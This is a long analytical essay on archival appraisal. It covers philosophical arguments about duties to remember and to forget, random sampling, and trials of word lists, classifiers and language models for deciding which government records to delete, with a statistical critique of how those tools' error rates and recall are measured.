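In *The Ethics of Memory*, the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit distinguishes thick relations, which people have with family, friends and fellow members of a nation, from thin relations, which they have with strangers simply as human beings. He argues that most duties to remember belong to thick relations, because remembering someone is part of caring about them. One of his examples, discussed in a Hoover Institution essay, is an Israeli colonel who admitted that he couldn't remember a soldier's name. The public took offence because it expected comrades in arms to care about each other.

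Margalit extends this to whole communities. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he compares memory to health care in a welfare state. Citizens together must ensure that someone looks after the sick, but no citizen has to do the nursing herself. A community can likewise leave much of its remembering to institutions such as archives. The duty to maintain a community's memory applies only to people who want to remain a community with a shared past, and nobody has to belong to one. Margalit makes an exception for radical evil. In an interview with Bosetti in *Thick and Thin*, he gives Auschwitz, Hiroshima and the gulags as events that all humanity should remember.

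The review's main objection is that a theory built on communities of memory can only tell people to remember what they already remember. This is a serious gap for an archivist. Hardly anyone in the city remembers what is in the welfare office's files, so on Margalit's account it is hard to see why the community should start with them.

Jeffrey Blustein's *The Moral Demands of Memory* (2008) offers a way to fill the gap by starting from responsibility. A group that has done wrong ought to acknowledge it, which requires the group to remember what it did. If the city's caseworkers cut off women's benefits because of neighbours' gossip, the city has a reason to keep the files that show it, even if the public has forgotten. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* finds part of his argument from a group's identity to its obligations hard to follow, and notes that he deals almost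 entirely with unified groups. A city's residents are not very unified, and many of them arrived after the office closed. But the city council is still the same legal body, and it can take responsibility without the residents sharing an identity.

Blustein also argues for remembering the dead as individuals. According to Hoskins (2009), in *Bound to Remember*, some of his arguments appeal to good consequences and others to the attitudes that remembering expresses. Remembering a dead person affirms that her life had a point, continues duties of love and honour that her death didn't end, and keeps up a practice from which everyone hopes to benefit in turn. These arguments directly oppose the Grigg committee's approach, because a statistical sample does nothing for the people left out of it. But Blustein mainly has in mind the friends and relatives of the dead. A public archive has no such relationship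 with the city's claimants, and an entry in a register might express as much respect for them as a complete file of caseworkers' notes.

### Claims to be forgotten

There is also a case for forgetting. Blustein takes seriously Nietzsche's claim that people can be happy and act effectively only if they can forget much of the past, but reads it as a call for balance. The French historian Ernest Renan held that nations depend on forgetting, and even on historical error. The review of Margalit gives the example of France, which after the Second World War played down its collaboration with Germany.

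These are poor reasons to destroy records. A nation can stop talking about a grievance while keeping the papers in a closed archive, and Renan's observation doesn't establish which historical errors a country is entitled to keep. Margalit prefers granting amnesty without forgetting the wrongs. The German authorities could keep the files of the Stasi, the East German secret police, without treating every betrayal in them as a current crime.

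An individual's claim is harder to answer. Suppose a caseworker wrote down in 1985 whose razor he had found in a claimant's bathroom. She never agreed to this, and may want the page destroyed. The National Archives generally closes sensitive personal information for the person's lifetime, which it assumes to be 100 years from birth. Closure protects her from inquisitive readers. It does not help if she objects to the city possessing the page at all. (The Committee on Departmental Records considered a similar answer for firms that had given the government information in confidence, with a delay of fifty years, and left the matter open.)

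The same page is evidence of how the city treated her, so the city's duty to acknowledge a wrong may require it to keep the page against her wishes. Another claimant might want her own page preserved as evidence of how she was treated. Where claimants are alive and easy to find, the archive should ask them and give their answers considerable weight. Software could find every page that mentions a razor or a man's shoes, but that would not resolve the conflict between the two claims.

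### What a score measures

A system that sorts records has to be tested on records that already have answers attached, and those answers usually come from past decisions. Kuppili Venkata and colleagues gave the companies in the National Archives' trials 118,677 files from the archive's own document system. Each file carried one of 20 retention labels, four of which meant permanent preservation. A records team had labelled folders, and each file had inherited its folder's label, so nobody had judged the files one by one for the trials. A duplicate agenda in a folder marked for preservation would therefore count as a record worth keeping, and a system that rejected it would be marked wrong.

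A high score on such a test shows that the system agrees with earlier decisions, not that those decisions were correct. Suppose someone had trained a system around 1960 on decisions that strictly followed the Grigg committee's principle. It would have learned to discard papers about named individuals and scored very well on the next year's papers, because officials were applying the same principle to them. Its score would have stayed high as interest in family history grew, unless officials changed their decisions.

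The natural reply is that archivists are experts, and that agreement among experts is evidence of the truth. The eighteenth-century French philosopher Condorcet gave a mathematical argument for this. If each archivist is right about a file 70% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 78% of the time, and the majority in a group of five about 84%. With enough archivists, the majority is almost certain to be right.

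Condorcet's result holds only if each archivist is right more often than not, which presupposes that there is a right answer, and if archivists make their mistakes independently. Archivists who trained together and follow the same guidance tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps much less. In 1954 the Grigg committee and the Society of Genealogists agreed about service records, but both were looking at the same low demand. Inherited labels are even weaker evidence, because one decision about a folder of 500 files appears in the data as 500 answers.

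The reply is still right about many files. Archivists of every school would throw away a blank form or the fourth copy of a circular, and because they would do so for different reasons, their agreement is evidence that the decision is right. For these files, a high score against expert decisions suggests that a system is choosing well. A high score means less for the welfare office's case files, because Schellenberg and Cook would have kept different ones. A better test would have several archivists label the same files without conferring, and report the system's results separately for the files they agreed on and the files they didn't. On the disputed files, a score could show whose judgement the system resembled but not whether the system was correct, and someone would still have to decide whose judgement should prevail.

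### Choosing at random

Klumpenhouwer's *Concepts of value in the archival appraisal literature* starts from the premise that appraisal applies ideas about value to records. Random sampling is almost an exception. The archivist numbers the 50,000 welfare files, has a computer draw 1,500 of the numbers, and keeps those files without asking whether any of them matters. Every file has the same 3% chance of being kept, so nobody's opinion of the claimants can affect which ones are kept. The methods Schellenberg and Booms used on long runs of files look similar but lack this property, because selecting typical counties or surnames beginning with "La" is not random.

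A random sample is very good for answering questions about the whole. If the office refused 20% of its claimants, the sample will usually give a figure between 18% and 22%. A historian in 2090 could use the same sample to measure, with similar precision, something no archivist today would think of recording.

Random sampling is bad at almost everything else. A granddaughter looking for one claimant's file has a 97% chance of finding it gone. If 40 of the files concern refugees from one country, there is roughly a 30% chance that none of them survives. Random sampling also separates files that refer to one another, just as sampling single messages would break up email threads. And it ignores whatever the archivist knows about the files. If she could have picked out 1,500 files that any reader would agree were the most revealing, a random draw would save only 45 of them on average.

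The method also needs more judgement than it first appears to. Nobody would keep a random 3% of a cabinet's minutes, so someone has to decide which series contain files similar enough to sample, and how large the sample should be. Archivists may also be tempted to improve a sample by choosing notable records. Denning's committee considered 722 classes of court records and proposed to keep samples of 83 of them. Sir Robert Somerville, who chaired the British Records Association, accused it of "picking out the plums", because it chose some of the samples for their connection with well-known people. An archive can keep such records, but it should store and describe them separately, or later readers will take famous litigants for ordinary ones.

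Sampling works best alongside deliberate selection, in case the selector's idea of value is wrong. An archive could let archivists or software choose most of what it keeps, then add a random sample of what they rejected. If the Cabinet Office had kept a random 1% of the 1.5 million items it deleted in 2022, it would have about 15,000. Later readers could use those to estimate what else was deleted and to judge the selection criteria by standards that nobody holds yet. The archive would have to close the sample to most readers for decades, and staff would need a lawful reason to keep the personal information in it.

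## How do automated systems sort records, and how well?

Archives and government departments have tried three ways of sorting records with software: lists of weighted words, classifiers that learn from past decisions, and large language models. Their results are hard to compare because one office reports its errors as a share of all the files it examined, another reports several measures, and a museum counted any reasonable answer as a success. The measures are easiest to explain with an invented case.

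Suppose a department has 1,000 old files, and archivists agree that 50 are worth keeping. A tool keeps 60 and deletes the other 940.

| | Worth keeping | Not worth keeping |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool keeps** | 40 | 20 (needless retention) |
| **Tool deletes** | 10 (wrongful deletion) | 930 |

Recall is the share of the records worth keeping that the tool keeps, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of the records it keeps that are worth keeping, here 40 out of 60, or 67%. Low recall means the archive loses records it should have had, and low precision means it takes in many that aren't worth keeping.

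Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 97% in this case. Prevalence, the share of the collection worth keeping, is only 5%, so a tool that deleted all 1,000 files would still be 95% accurate. The accuracy figure therefore mostly reflects how well the tool identifies files not worth keeping.

Sources also name the errors differently. The Cabinet Office calls a wrongful deletion a false positive because its tool looks for files to delete, while Kuppili Venkata and colleagues call it a false negative because their tools looked for files to keep. This choice also changes what precision and recall measure, so *AI Insights* counts wrongful deletions against precision, although by the definitions above they lower recall.

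### Weighted word lists

The Cabinet Office's tool scores files using the Lexicon, a list of weighted terms typical of either worthless or valuable documents. According to *Automated Digital Document Review*, the office's public record of the tool from February 2024, archivists first remove obvious rubbish from the top-level folders, along with file formats they believe never hold anything useful. The software then searches the title, folder path and text of each remaining file for the Lexicon's terms.

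The resulting score estimates how likely the file is to be worthless. A term counts for more if it appears often in the file, and for less if it appears in many other files. In the textbook version, the total number of files is divided by the number that contain the term, and the logarithm of the result measures the term's rarity. Using logarithms to base 10, a term found in one file out of 1,000 counts for 3, a term found in half the files counts for 0.3, and a term found in all of them counts for 0. Ten matches raise the score more in a short note than in a 5,000-word report, and a match in a title is especially strong evidence because titles are short. Staff read samples of files with different scores and then choose the score at which the tool recommends deletion.

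The tool's recommendations also depend on file format. From experience and sampling, staff expected at least 15% of the files in some formats, such as PDF, to be valuable, but no more than 1% in others, such as icons and database scripts. The tool recommends deleting a file in a higher-value format only if it finds at least one term that suggests rubbish and none that suggests value. For example, it would recommend deleting an email that contains "admin", "stuff" and "template" but nothing from the valuable list. For lower-value formats, it recommends deletion if it finds no valuable terms. It never recommends deleting .pst files, which hold whole mailboxes.

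If the software cannot read a file's contents, it can use only the title and folder path. The department gives a PDF called "RE inv: August workshop" as one example of a file to delete, whatever it contains. The disfavoured formats include .wp, an extension used by WordPerfect, a word processor common in offices in the 1990s. The tool treats a Word document with no text as empty, so it would presumably discard one that held only a pasted picture of a letter, unless the software could read text in pictures.

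A word list lets staff work out exactly why the tool listed a file, and the same file in the same collection always gets the same score. But words are only clues to value. If the official working on the flood barrier wrote "She prefers the second one, go ahead", her email might settle where the barrier was built without containing any term from the list. The Cabinet Office considered training a classifier instead, but had too few labelled files to train it on and too few staff with the skills.

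Senior officials approved the Lexicon on 30 June 2022. On 22 July, the department destroyed 1,663,180 files in the first deletions based on it. By early 2024, the tool had reviewed 5.1 million files. Under the procedure, an archivist must check and test the list of recommended deletions, and the departmental record officer, who is responsible for compliance with the Public Records Act, must give permission by email. Staff save the search code and the Lexicon's terms with the list so that they can explain a deletion to anyone who asks about it under the Freedom of Information Act. The Cabinet Office states that no appeal is possible after deletion because nobody can recover the file.

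In practice, the tool is closer to level 3, where officials accept a method and let it run, because no officer can consider each of the more than 1.6 million files. The department describes deletion as a human decision, which would put the tool at level 2, where software recommends and a person decides.

The Cabinet Office estimates that the tool's error rate is probably less than 0.6%, compared with about 1% for people in its tests, and concludes that automation is consistently more accurate. The evidence for this comparison is thin. The department says that its reviewers had previously worked only on paper, that nobody had tried to review digital files at scale, and that the earlier error rate was unknown because staff had often not recorded their reasons. The 1% is therefore the error rate for people in the project's tests, not a measure of how well the department chose records before.

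Neither percentage measures recall. The department allows the tool to wrongly mark up to 1% of the files it reviews for deletion, and most of the files it reviews are rubbish. The tool in the invented department wrongly deleted 10 of 1,000 files, which is within the limit, but those 10 were a fifth of the files worth keeping. If fewer than 1% of the files in a collection were valuable, a tool could delete every valuable file and still meet the standard.

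The samples used to check these tools may also be too small. The Cabinet Office suggests checking 10% of a collection or, if that is too many, 1,000 files chosen at random. If a team checked 1,000 files and found six wrongful deletions, the rate in the sample would be 0.6%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.2% and 1.3%. The team could not conclude that the tool does better than people who make mistakes 1% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%, the team would have to find no more than four wrongful deletions.

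Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office taps data analytics firm for 'spring clean'* reports that Automated Intelligence, a Belfast firm, supplied the software under a two-year contract at £124,000 a year. The total of £248,000 is about an eighth of the department's £2 million estimate for human readers, but it excludes the time staff spent building the Lexicon.

The algorithm can explain only a small part of the halt in the growth of the Cabinet Office's digital holdings, although a conference speaker credited it with helping, according to UKAuthority's *Cabinet Office applies algorithm for data disposal*. The holdings rose from 305 million digital objects in 2018–19 to 634 million in 2021–22, an average of about 110 million a year, and then fell slightly to 630 million. The tool reviewed 5.1 million files, so even deleting all of them would have offset less than 5% of one year's growth.

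### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier uses examples instead of a word list. Staff give it labelled records, and it calculates which words go with which label. Kuppili Venkata and colleagues tested this approach at the National Archives in about 2020, using five commercial products and a tool that the archive's staff wrote with free software. The technology has advanced a lot since then, but the trial is still useful because they reported recall and precision, which later trials often have not included.

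The trial used 95,402 text documents from the archive's own filing system, with labels inherited from their folders, a possible source of bias. The team told the suppliers to use only the documents' contents, because the folders would have made the test too easy. A simple series of questions about features such as file type and top-level folder predicted the labels with 93.4% accuracy without using the text, but a typical collection from the late 1990s has no such tidy folders.

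The archive's own tool converted each document to plain text, dropped common words such as "is", reduced variants such as "walking" to "walk", and counted the remaining words. Staff trained it on part of the collection and tested it on 18,767 other documents, 4,296 of which were labelled for permanent preservation. They compared two main ways of learning from the word counts.

Naive Bayes treats each word as separate evidence, but in real documents some words tend to appear together. An email that mentions a flood is more likely than most to mention a barrier, and Naive Bayes counts both words in full, as if they were unrelated. Logistic regression sets the weights of all the words together, so words that usually appear together share the weight.

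In its simplest form, with only two possible outcomes, logistic regression adds up the weights of the words in a document to get a total, *s*, and turns it into a probability that the document is worth keeping:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*))

Suppose that every document starts at −2, "minister" adds 1.5, "options" adds 1, and "lunch" subtracts 2. An email containing "minister" and "options" has a total of 0.5, which gives a probability of 62%. If it also mentions lunch, the total falls to −1.5 and the probability to 18%. With a cut-off of 50%, the tool would keep the first email and reject the second. Lowering the cut-off to 15% would save both, along with a good deal of correspondence about lunch. (The archive's tool had an extra step. It predicted a document's retention label, and then looked up whether that label meant permanent preservation.)

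Naive Bayes was 84% accurate, while a tool that rejected everything would have been 77% accurate. Naive Bayes had 98% precision but only 30% recall, so it would have rejected about 3,000 of the 4,296 documents labelled for preservation. Logistic regression did much better, with 96% accuracy, 93% precision and 90% recall. It missed about 430 documents and needlessly kept about 290.

To the team's surprise, this simple model outperformed all five commercial products. The difference in recall between the best and worst tools was 31 percentage points. Much of that gap may be due to how many examples each tool learned from. The archive's tool used 96% of the data, while one of the weakest products used 6%, because its users had to label each example by hand. Kuppili Venkata and colleagues point out that a real department would also have to label examples by hand. It would have little need for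 the software if its staff could read and label tens of thousands of documents.

The best model would also be less precise on an ordinary government backlog, where fewer documents are worth keeping. About 23% of the test documents were labelled for preservation, whereas departments used to select 2% to 5% of their paper records. If 3,000 documents in a collection of 100,000 were worth keeping, and the model still found 90% of them and wrongly kept 2% of the rest, it would keep 2,700 valuable documents and about 1,900 worthless ones. Its precision would fall from 93% to 58%.

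Rare kinds of record are also hard to classify. One of the four labels for permanent preservation had hardly any examples, and the team warned that a classifier might never learn to recognise it and so reject every document of that kind. The overall score would barely change. A very common class can also inflate the score, since a tool can do well by recognising little else. State Archives NSW's *Case Study* of an Australian pilot urges caution because a single class dominated the files the pilot used.

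The National Archives team also tried a model on 50,697 unlabelled files from a shared drive, which is much closer to what departments have. The model selected 32 files for permanent preservation, and staff agreed with all 32, so precision was perfect but on a very small number of files. Recall is unknown, because the team would have had to check the other 50,000 or so files for any the model had missed.

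The National Archives' *Using AI for digital selection in government* says that commercial tools can help records managers select records but cannot replace their expertise. None of the products could explain an individual prediction. Kuppili Venkata and colleagues also had no figures for how well people did the same task, so they could not say whether 90% recall was good.

New Zealand ran a smaller trial in 2022. Archives New Zealand's *Archives in the cloud* (2024) describes how Amazon and a Microsoft partner each trained classifiers, free of charge, to choose the correct disposal rule for a government record. The Microsoft system's accuracy rose from between 35% and 45% with 100 training documents to between 75% and 85% with 1,000. Amazon's fifth attempt reached 88%. The archive called this a high level of accuracy but did not report recall. The trial used only about 1,400 records, all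 from one ministry's preparations for the year 2000 computer bug. If the Microsoft system learned from 1,000 of them, at most about 400 were left to test it on. The archive left open how much error it would accept if the software's choices led directly to records being destroyed.

### Discarding email in Illinois

The trials in London and New Zealand destroyed nothing. A project in Illinois, completed in 2020, used a classifier to decide which emails to discard. COPTR's *Appraise email and other large, unstructured text collections*, an entry in a registry of digital preservation tools, describes the method. The University of Illinois and the Illinois State Archives had 5.3 million messages from 68 senior state officials, written between 2000 and 2014. Lawyers already used similar software, called predictive coding, to find documents relevant to a case.

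An archivist labels a sample of perhaps 1,000 documents as archival or not, and sets it aside as a control. She then labels about 200 others and trains a classifier on those. The classifier scores the control sample, and she checks its accuracy at a cut-off low enough to catch 95% of the archival documents. If the accuracy is below 80%, she labels more training documents and tries again. Once it is high enough, the classifier scores the whole collection. The archive keeps everything at or above the cut-off and discards the rest, apart from basic details such as sender, recipients, date and subject line.

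The project kept 2.4 million messages and attachments. It estimated that 1.4 million of these were worth keeping and 1 million were not, and that 70,000 of the items it discarded should have been kept. Those numbers give a recall of about 95% and a precision of about 58%. The archivists had chosen the cut-off to produce that recall, which lowered the precision.

The 70,000 wrongful deletions are an estimate. Staff reviewed only about 0.1% of the documents, which took some 50 hours, and the totals appear to be projected from that share. If roughly 315 of the 1,000 control documents were archival, as the totals would suggest, the true recall could plausibly be between 92% and 97%, which would mean between about 45,000 and 120,000 wrongful deletions.

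Even so, the project is a better model for other archives than the Cabinet Office's. It set its target in terms of the records worth keeping and published an estimate of how many it had lost. It also kept an outline of each discarded message, so historians can still see who wrote to whom, on what day and under what subject line. West reports labour savings of 99.4% in *Processing Capstone Email Using Predictive Coding*, but the first lesson he lists is "Augmented not automated appraisal".

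### A museum tries a language model

Word lists and classifiers need preparation for each collection. A large language model needs much less, because it has learned from a huge amount of text and can follow written instructions. An archivist can give it the retention schedule and a description of a record and ask which rule applies.

*Can AI appraise Te Papa's public records?* (Watkins and Twist, February 2026) describes how Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum, tried using an AI model to sort its own administrative records, which go back to 1865. The museum had 32,000 records to match with classes in its retention schedules. A record's class determines whether the museum keeps it, transfers it to the national archive or destroys it. Most of the records are on paper, so the model worked from their descriptions in the museum's database instead of the records themselves.

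The museum first tried matching words without AI, which failed because the schedules use formal legal language and the descriptions do not. Even a shared word could have different meanings, such as "donation" for a gift of money or for a new object in the collection. Staff then loaded the schedules into a system built on OpenAI's models and told it to act as a strict appraiser and give a class, a level of confidence and a reason for each record.

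At first the language model confidently returned classes that did not exist, or mixed up the definitions of several. A language model can invent classes because it generates text rather than choosing from a fixed list. Staff improved the results by replacing the nested structure of the schedules with a flat table, writing clearer instructions, adding hints from a keyword search, and cutting general information that obscured the details of a record. A program checked whether each class existed and prompted the model again if it didn't.

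With these changes, the success rate in tests rose to around 75%. The system processed 1,000 records in three and a half hours for about NZ$12. At that rate, all 32,000 would have taken under five days and cost less than NZ$400.

Watkins told a reader that "success" meant the model had picked a plausible class, one that a human appraiser could reasonably have chosen from the same description. The success rate is therefore not comparable to recall, or even to the accuracy figures from the earlier trials. Many descriptions were vague enough to fit several classes, so two systems could disagree about every one of those records and both be counted as fully successful. The model's failed choices were often defensible in theory too, but didn't reflect something about the museum or its collections that a curator would have considered.

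That was the main reason the museum stopped. Te Papa would keep a record the model classed as research, but a very similar record classed as agency history would go to the national archive, which would affect the researchers and curators who used it. Choosing between the classes meant considering those effects, and Watkins and Twist concluded that they could not safely leave this to the model. Some of the context was missing because the museum, after consulting a curator of Māori knowledge, had withheld the notes on provenance and the names of associated people and places.

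The figure of three and a half hours also leaves out the considerable time spent checking the answers. If a quarter of the answers are unsatisfactory and nobody knows which, someone has to look at all of them. Reliable confidence scores would reduce this work. As Kuppili Venkata and colleagues explain, if a tool is right 99% of the time when its confidence score is 99%, staff can accept those answers and concentrate on the doubtful ones. Te Papa's model, however, had been confident about classes it had made up.

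A newer model would probably invent fewer classes and follow the structure of the schedules better, but it would still have to work from the same vague descriptions. Watkins and Twist suggest that the museum improve those descriptions before it tries again.

### Trials with newer models

No known published trial reports the recall of a 2025 or 2026 language model on real decisions about which records to destroy. The Illinois project, which used older technology, came closer than anything since.

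Archives have mostly used the new models for tasks other than choosing which records to keep. In February 2026, the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) updated a list of 14 current and planned uses of AI. Many help people search the holdings or describe records automatically, and others look for personal information. None is for appraisal or disposal, although a planned pilot would sort unstructured data into categories. In Britain, *AI Insights* reported in November 2025 that some departments had tried Microsoft's trainable classifiers in the systems staff use every day, but that there was no known mature use. It described other ideas, such as ranking whole mailboxes by importance or replacing chat messages with a daily summary, as experimental or at an early stage.

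Lack of skill partly explains this. The National Archives' *Digital ASSR Maturity Assessment Tool Introduction Document* (2025) says that records teams in most departments reported too few digital skills and no influence over the money they would need. Such a department might be able to buy a language model but would struggle to test it properly.

*Sifting the Digital Heap* (2026), a study by researchers at Loughborough and Oxford in partnership with the Cabinet Office, describes a way to combine the methods. John Sheridan of the National Archives told the researchers that a good system would work like a series of sieves. Simple tools would filter files by type and pick out names, and then classifiers and language models would flag the more valuable material for experts. This would save money because the expensive models would process only part of the collection. But a file that an early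 sieve discards never reaches the later ones. If each of three sieves kept 95% of the valuable records that reached it, about 86% would get through all three.

The best recent measurements come from law, where firms use language models to decide whether a document is relevant to a case. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (2026) compared one of the leading products with human reviewers and found a recall of 89% and a precision of 85%. The National Archives got similar figures from logistic regression several years earlier, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Lawyers can tell the model what the case is about, whereas an archivist deciding what to keep for readers in 2090 doesn't know what they will be looking for.

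A smaller test from June 2026 suggests that paying for a more expensive model may not help much. ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100-Document Responsiveness Test, Model Price Did Not Predict Accuracy* reports that Decover, a company that sells legal software, ran nine models on the same 100 documents and ranked them by F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The most expensive, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, came second to last with 0.76, while the winner scored 0.87 at about a quarter of the price. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which cost less than a third of a cent per document, found 22 of the 27 relevant documents. Because there were only 27, each miss lowered a model's recall by nearly four percentage points. Decover also used its own procedure for every model, and another might have produced a different order.

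## What does a wrongful deletion cost when it cannot be undone?

An archivist who keeps a worthless file can delete it later, but she can't recover a valuable one she has deleted, so the two mistakes shouldn't count equally. Accuracy counts them equally, which is one reason Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, object to it as a measure of medical software. A short calculation shows roughly how sure a system should be before it deletes anything.

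### When deletion is worth it

Let *p* be the chance that a record has lasting value, *L* the loss if someone destroys a record that has it, and *c* the cost of keeping a record. Keeping the record costs *c* whether or not it turns out to matter. Deleting it costs nothing if it is worthless and *L* if it is valuable, so the average cost of deletion is *p* × *L*. The archive should delete only if that is less than *c*, or in other words only if

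*p* < *c* / *L*

If losing a valuable record is 200 times as bad as paying to keep one, the system should delete a file only when the chance that it is valuable is below 1 in 200, or 0.5%. In the earlier logistic regression example, a tool with a 50% cut-off rejected an email that had an 18% chance of being worth keeping. At the 200-to-1 ratio, the expected loss from deleting that email is 36 times the cost of keeping it.

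The usual formula for the threshold is *c*/(*c* + *L*), which *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives in its own notation. It counts the cost of keeping a record only when the record proves worthless. Here it gives 1/201, and the difference is too small to matter.

An archive can also pay someone to read the file. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) works out the thresholds for this case, using heart patients as its example and assuming the reviewer never makes a mistake. Suppose keeping a file costs £1, reading it costs 20 pence and losing a valuable one costs £200. The software should delete a file unread only if *p* is below 0.1%, keep it unread if *p* is above 80%, and send everything in between to a person. Reading is never worth the money if it costs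 more than keeping the file, which may well be true of many digital files because they take up almost no space.

### What the probability has to mean

The rule fails if *p* is wrong. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about four of every 1,000 files it scores at 0.4% are worth keeping. If 20 are actually worth keeping, each deletion saves *c* but loses 4*c* on average, and the archive would have done better to keep all 1,000.

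*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that commercial language models were overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for the probability that each answer was right. Each model's score was the average squared gap between that probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Five models did worse than someone who guesses at random and always claims to be 25% sure. The two best did about as well as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question.

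Even the best of these scores would do little to reassure an archivist, because squaring makes small errors in low probabilities count for almost nothing. If a model gives files a 0.4% chance when the true chance is 2%, its average gets worse by less than 0.0003. Nobody would notice that difference among the models' averages, which ran from about 0.10 to 0.37, but every one of those files would be on the wrong side of the threshold.

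Flores and colleagues point out that a model needs to be calibrated only near the threshold. It can score a file at 30% when the true chance that it is valuable is 60%, as long as the files it scores below 0.5% really do have less than a 0.5% chance. But valuable files are rare, and *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) finds that calibration gets worse as one class gets rarer. A common remedy is to discard most of the worthless examples before training to make the classes more even. According to *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), this distorts the probabilities further, and the distortion grows with the imbalance.

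Moving a model from one collection to another causes a similar problem. Suppose staff train it on a shared drive where 3% of the files are worth keeping, then run it on files from a minister's private office, where 30% are. If valuable files look the same in both places, staff can use Bayes' rule to correct each score, multiplying its odds by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old, which is about 14. Without this correction, the system would delete a file that scores 0.4% in the minister's office, even though its chance of being worth keeping is about 5%.

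A model can also be right on average but wrong about particular files. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) explains that calibration is a property of groups. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 files a 0.4% chance of having value, when 900 are canteen menus with no value and 100 are scanned letters with a 4% chance each. The score is perfectly calibrated, but the letters should still have been kept.

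### Putting a price on the loss

Even *c* is hard to estimate. *Digital appraisal*, a sales page from the Cabinet Office's supplier, Automated Intelligence, claims a saving of £0.5 million a year on storing 11 million files, or about 4.5 pence a file. But Civil Service World reports that the collection is about 4 terabytes, which would fit on one ordinary hard disk. Most of the claimed saving presumably came from switching off the old computer system that held the files. If managed storage cost £300 a terabyte each year, storing each file would cost about a hundredth of a penny a year. The two estimates differ by a factor of roughly 400, and the thresholds calculated from them would differ by the same factor.

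Checking a kept file for sensitive content before release may cost more than storing it. At the supplier's figure, storing a file for 20 years and reading it once for 20 pence would cost about £1.10. A threshold of 0.5% would then imply that a valuable record is worth £220, which is not obviously too high or too low.

Nobody has a good way to estimate *L*, since many losses have no price and most of the people who would miss a record have not been born. The loss also depends on what else survives. Losing the flood barrier email matters very little if the minutes contain the same information.

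A calculation from legal work suggests that this happens often. *FOMO* (2021) considers lawyers who have found 100,000 relevant documents and missed about 25,000. It estimates a 2.6% chance that the missed documents contain a topic absent from the ones found, or 4.3% if the lawyers found only 60% of what was relevant. This is an argument for a lower *L*, since historians also work from overlapping sources. But the calculation assumes that the missed documents are much like the ones found, and a word list that doesn't work on scanned letters misses the same kind of document every time. The argument also doesn't help with case files, because one claimant's file can't replace another's.

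The harm from deletions also doesn't simply add up, because the harm from each one depends on which other records survive. If a million similar files each have a 0.4% chance of being valuable, an archive following the rule will delete all of them, including about 4,000 that matter. The first of those 4,000 losses may do little harm, but the last may leave nobody able to write about the subject, especially if other archives use the same tool and have made the same mistake. An archive should therefore assess whole groups of files before it applies a threshold to single ones.

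### A tenth gone, within the limit

Suppose a system like the National Archives' best model reviews 1,000,000 files, of which 3% are worth keeping. As in the earlier calculation, its recall is 90% and its precision 58%.

| | Worth keeping | Not worth keeping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System keeps** | 27,000 | 19,400 | 46,400 |
| **System deletes** | 3,000 | 950,600 | 953,600 |

The 3,000 wrongful deletions are 0.3% of the files reviewed, well within the 1% that the Cabinet Office allows, but they are a tenth of the files worth keeping.

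Whether that is a bad result depends on *L*. The deletions save 953,600 times *c* and lose 3,000 times *L*, so they are worth it on average if *L* is less than about 318 times *c*. The archive benefits from the deletions if *L* is 200 times *c*, but would have done better to keep everything if *L* is 400 times *c*. The 1% limit cannot distinguish these cases because it ignores both *c* and *L*, and how strict it is for a system changes with prevalence.

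| Prevalence | Valuable files in 1,000,000 | Wrongful deletions allowed | Lowest recall that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | all 5,000 | 0% |
| 2% | 20,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 3% | 30,000 | 10,000 | 67% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 10,000 | 80% |
| 15% | 150,000 | 10,000 | 93% |

The limit is strictest where valuable files are common and, at a prevalence of 0.5%, would let an official delete the whole collection.

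The Cabinet Office's estimated error rate is probably less than 0.6%. The tool wrongly deleted up to about 10,000 files if that is a share of the 1,663,180 the Cabinet Office deleted in July 2022, or up to about 30,600 if it is a share of the 5.1 million reviewed by early 2024. The second reading fits better because the Cabinet Office defines its limit as a share of "files reviewed", and in the pilot it measured errors on a random sample from the collection, not from the list of deletions.

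If all 30,600 errors were wrongful deletions, they would make up 1.8% of the 1.66 million files deleted, more than three times the 0.5% threshold. If 2% to 5% of the 5.1 million files were worth keeping, the old range for paper, the system would have deleted 12% to 30% of the files worth keeping. These are upper estimates. The department also describes the result as at least 99.4% accurate, and if that figure counts files kept needlessly as errors, wrongful deletions are only part of the 0.6%.

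### What 1,000 files can show

As the last section explained, six wrongful deletions in a random sample of 1,000 files are compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 1.3%. Over 5.1 million files, that means about 11,000 to 66,000 lost records.

Recall is even harder to estimate, because only the valuable files in the sample can be used to measure it. At 3% prevalence, a sample of 1,000 files contains about 30 valuable ones. If the system keeps 27 of them, its recall appears to be 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 73% and 98%. The system might therefore have deleted anywhere from 600 to 8,000 of the 30,000 valuable files in the full collection. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) notes that single-number estimates go most seriously wrong in large collections with low prevalence, like this one.

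*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from legal practice in which a sample that looks large still leaves much uncertainty about what was missed. A review of 500,000 documents, about 10,000 of them relevant, rejects 491,500. The lawyers check 1,500 of the rejected documents and find ten relevant ones, or 0.67%. Even that low rate implies about 3,290 missed documents and a recall (the share of relevant documents found) of 67%, with a plausible range from 41% to 83%. The true range is wider, since the 10,000 is itself an estimate. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells document-review software, so they have no obvious motive to make such reviews look unreliable.

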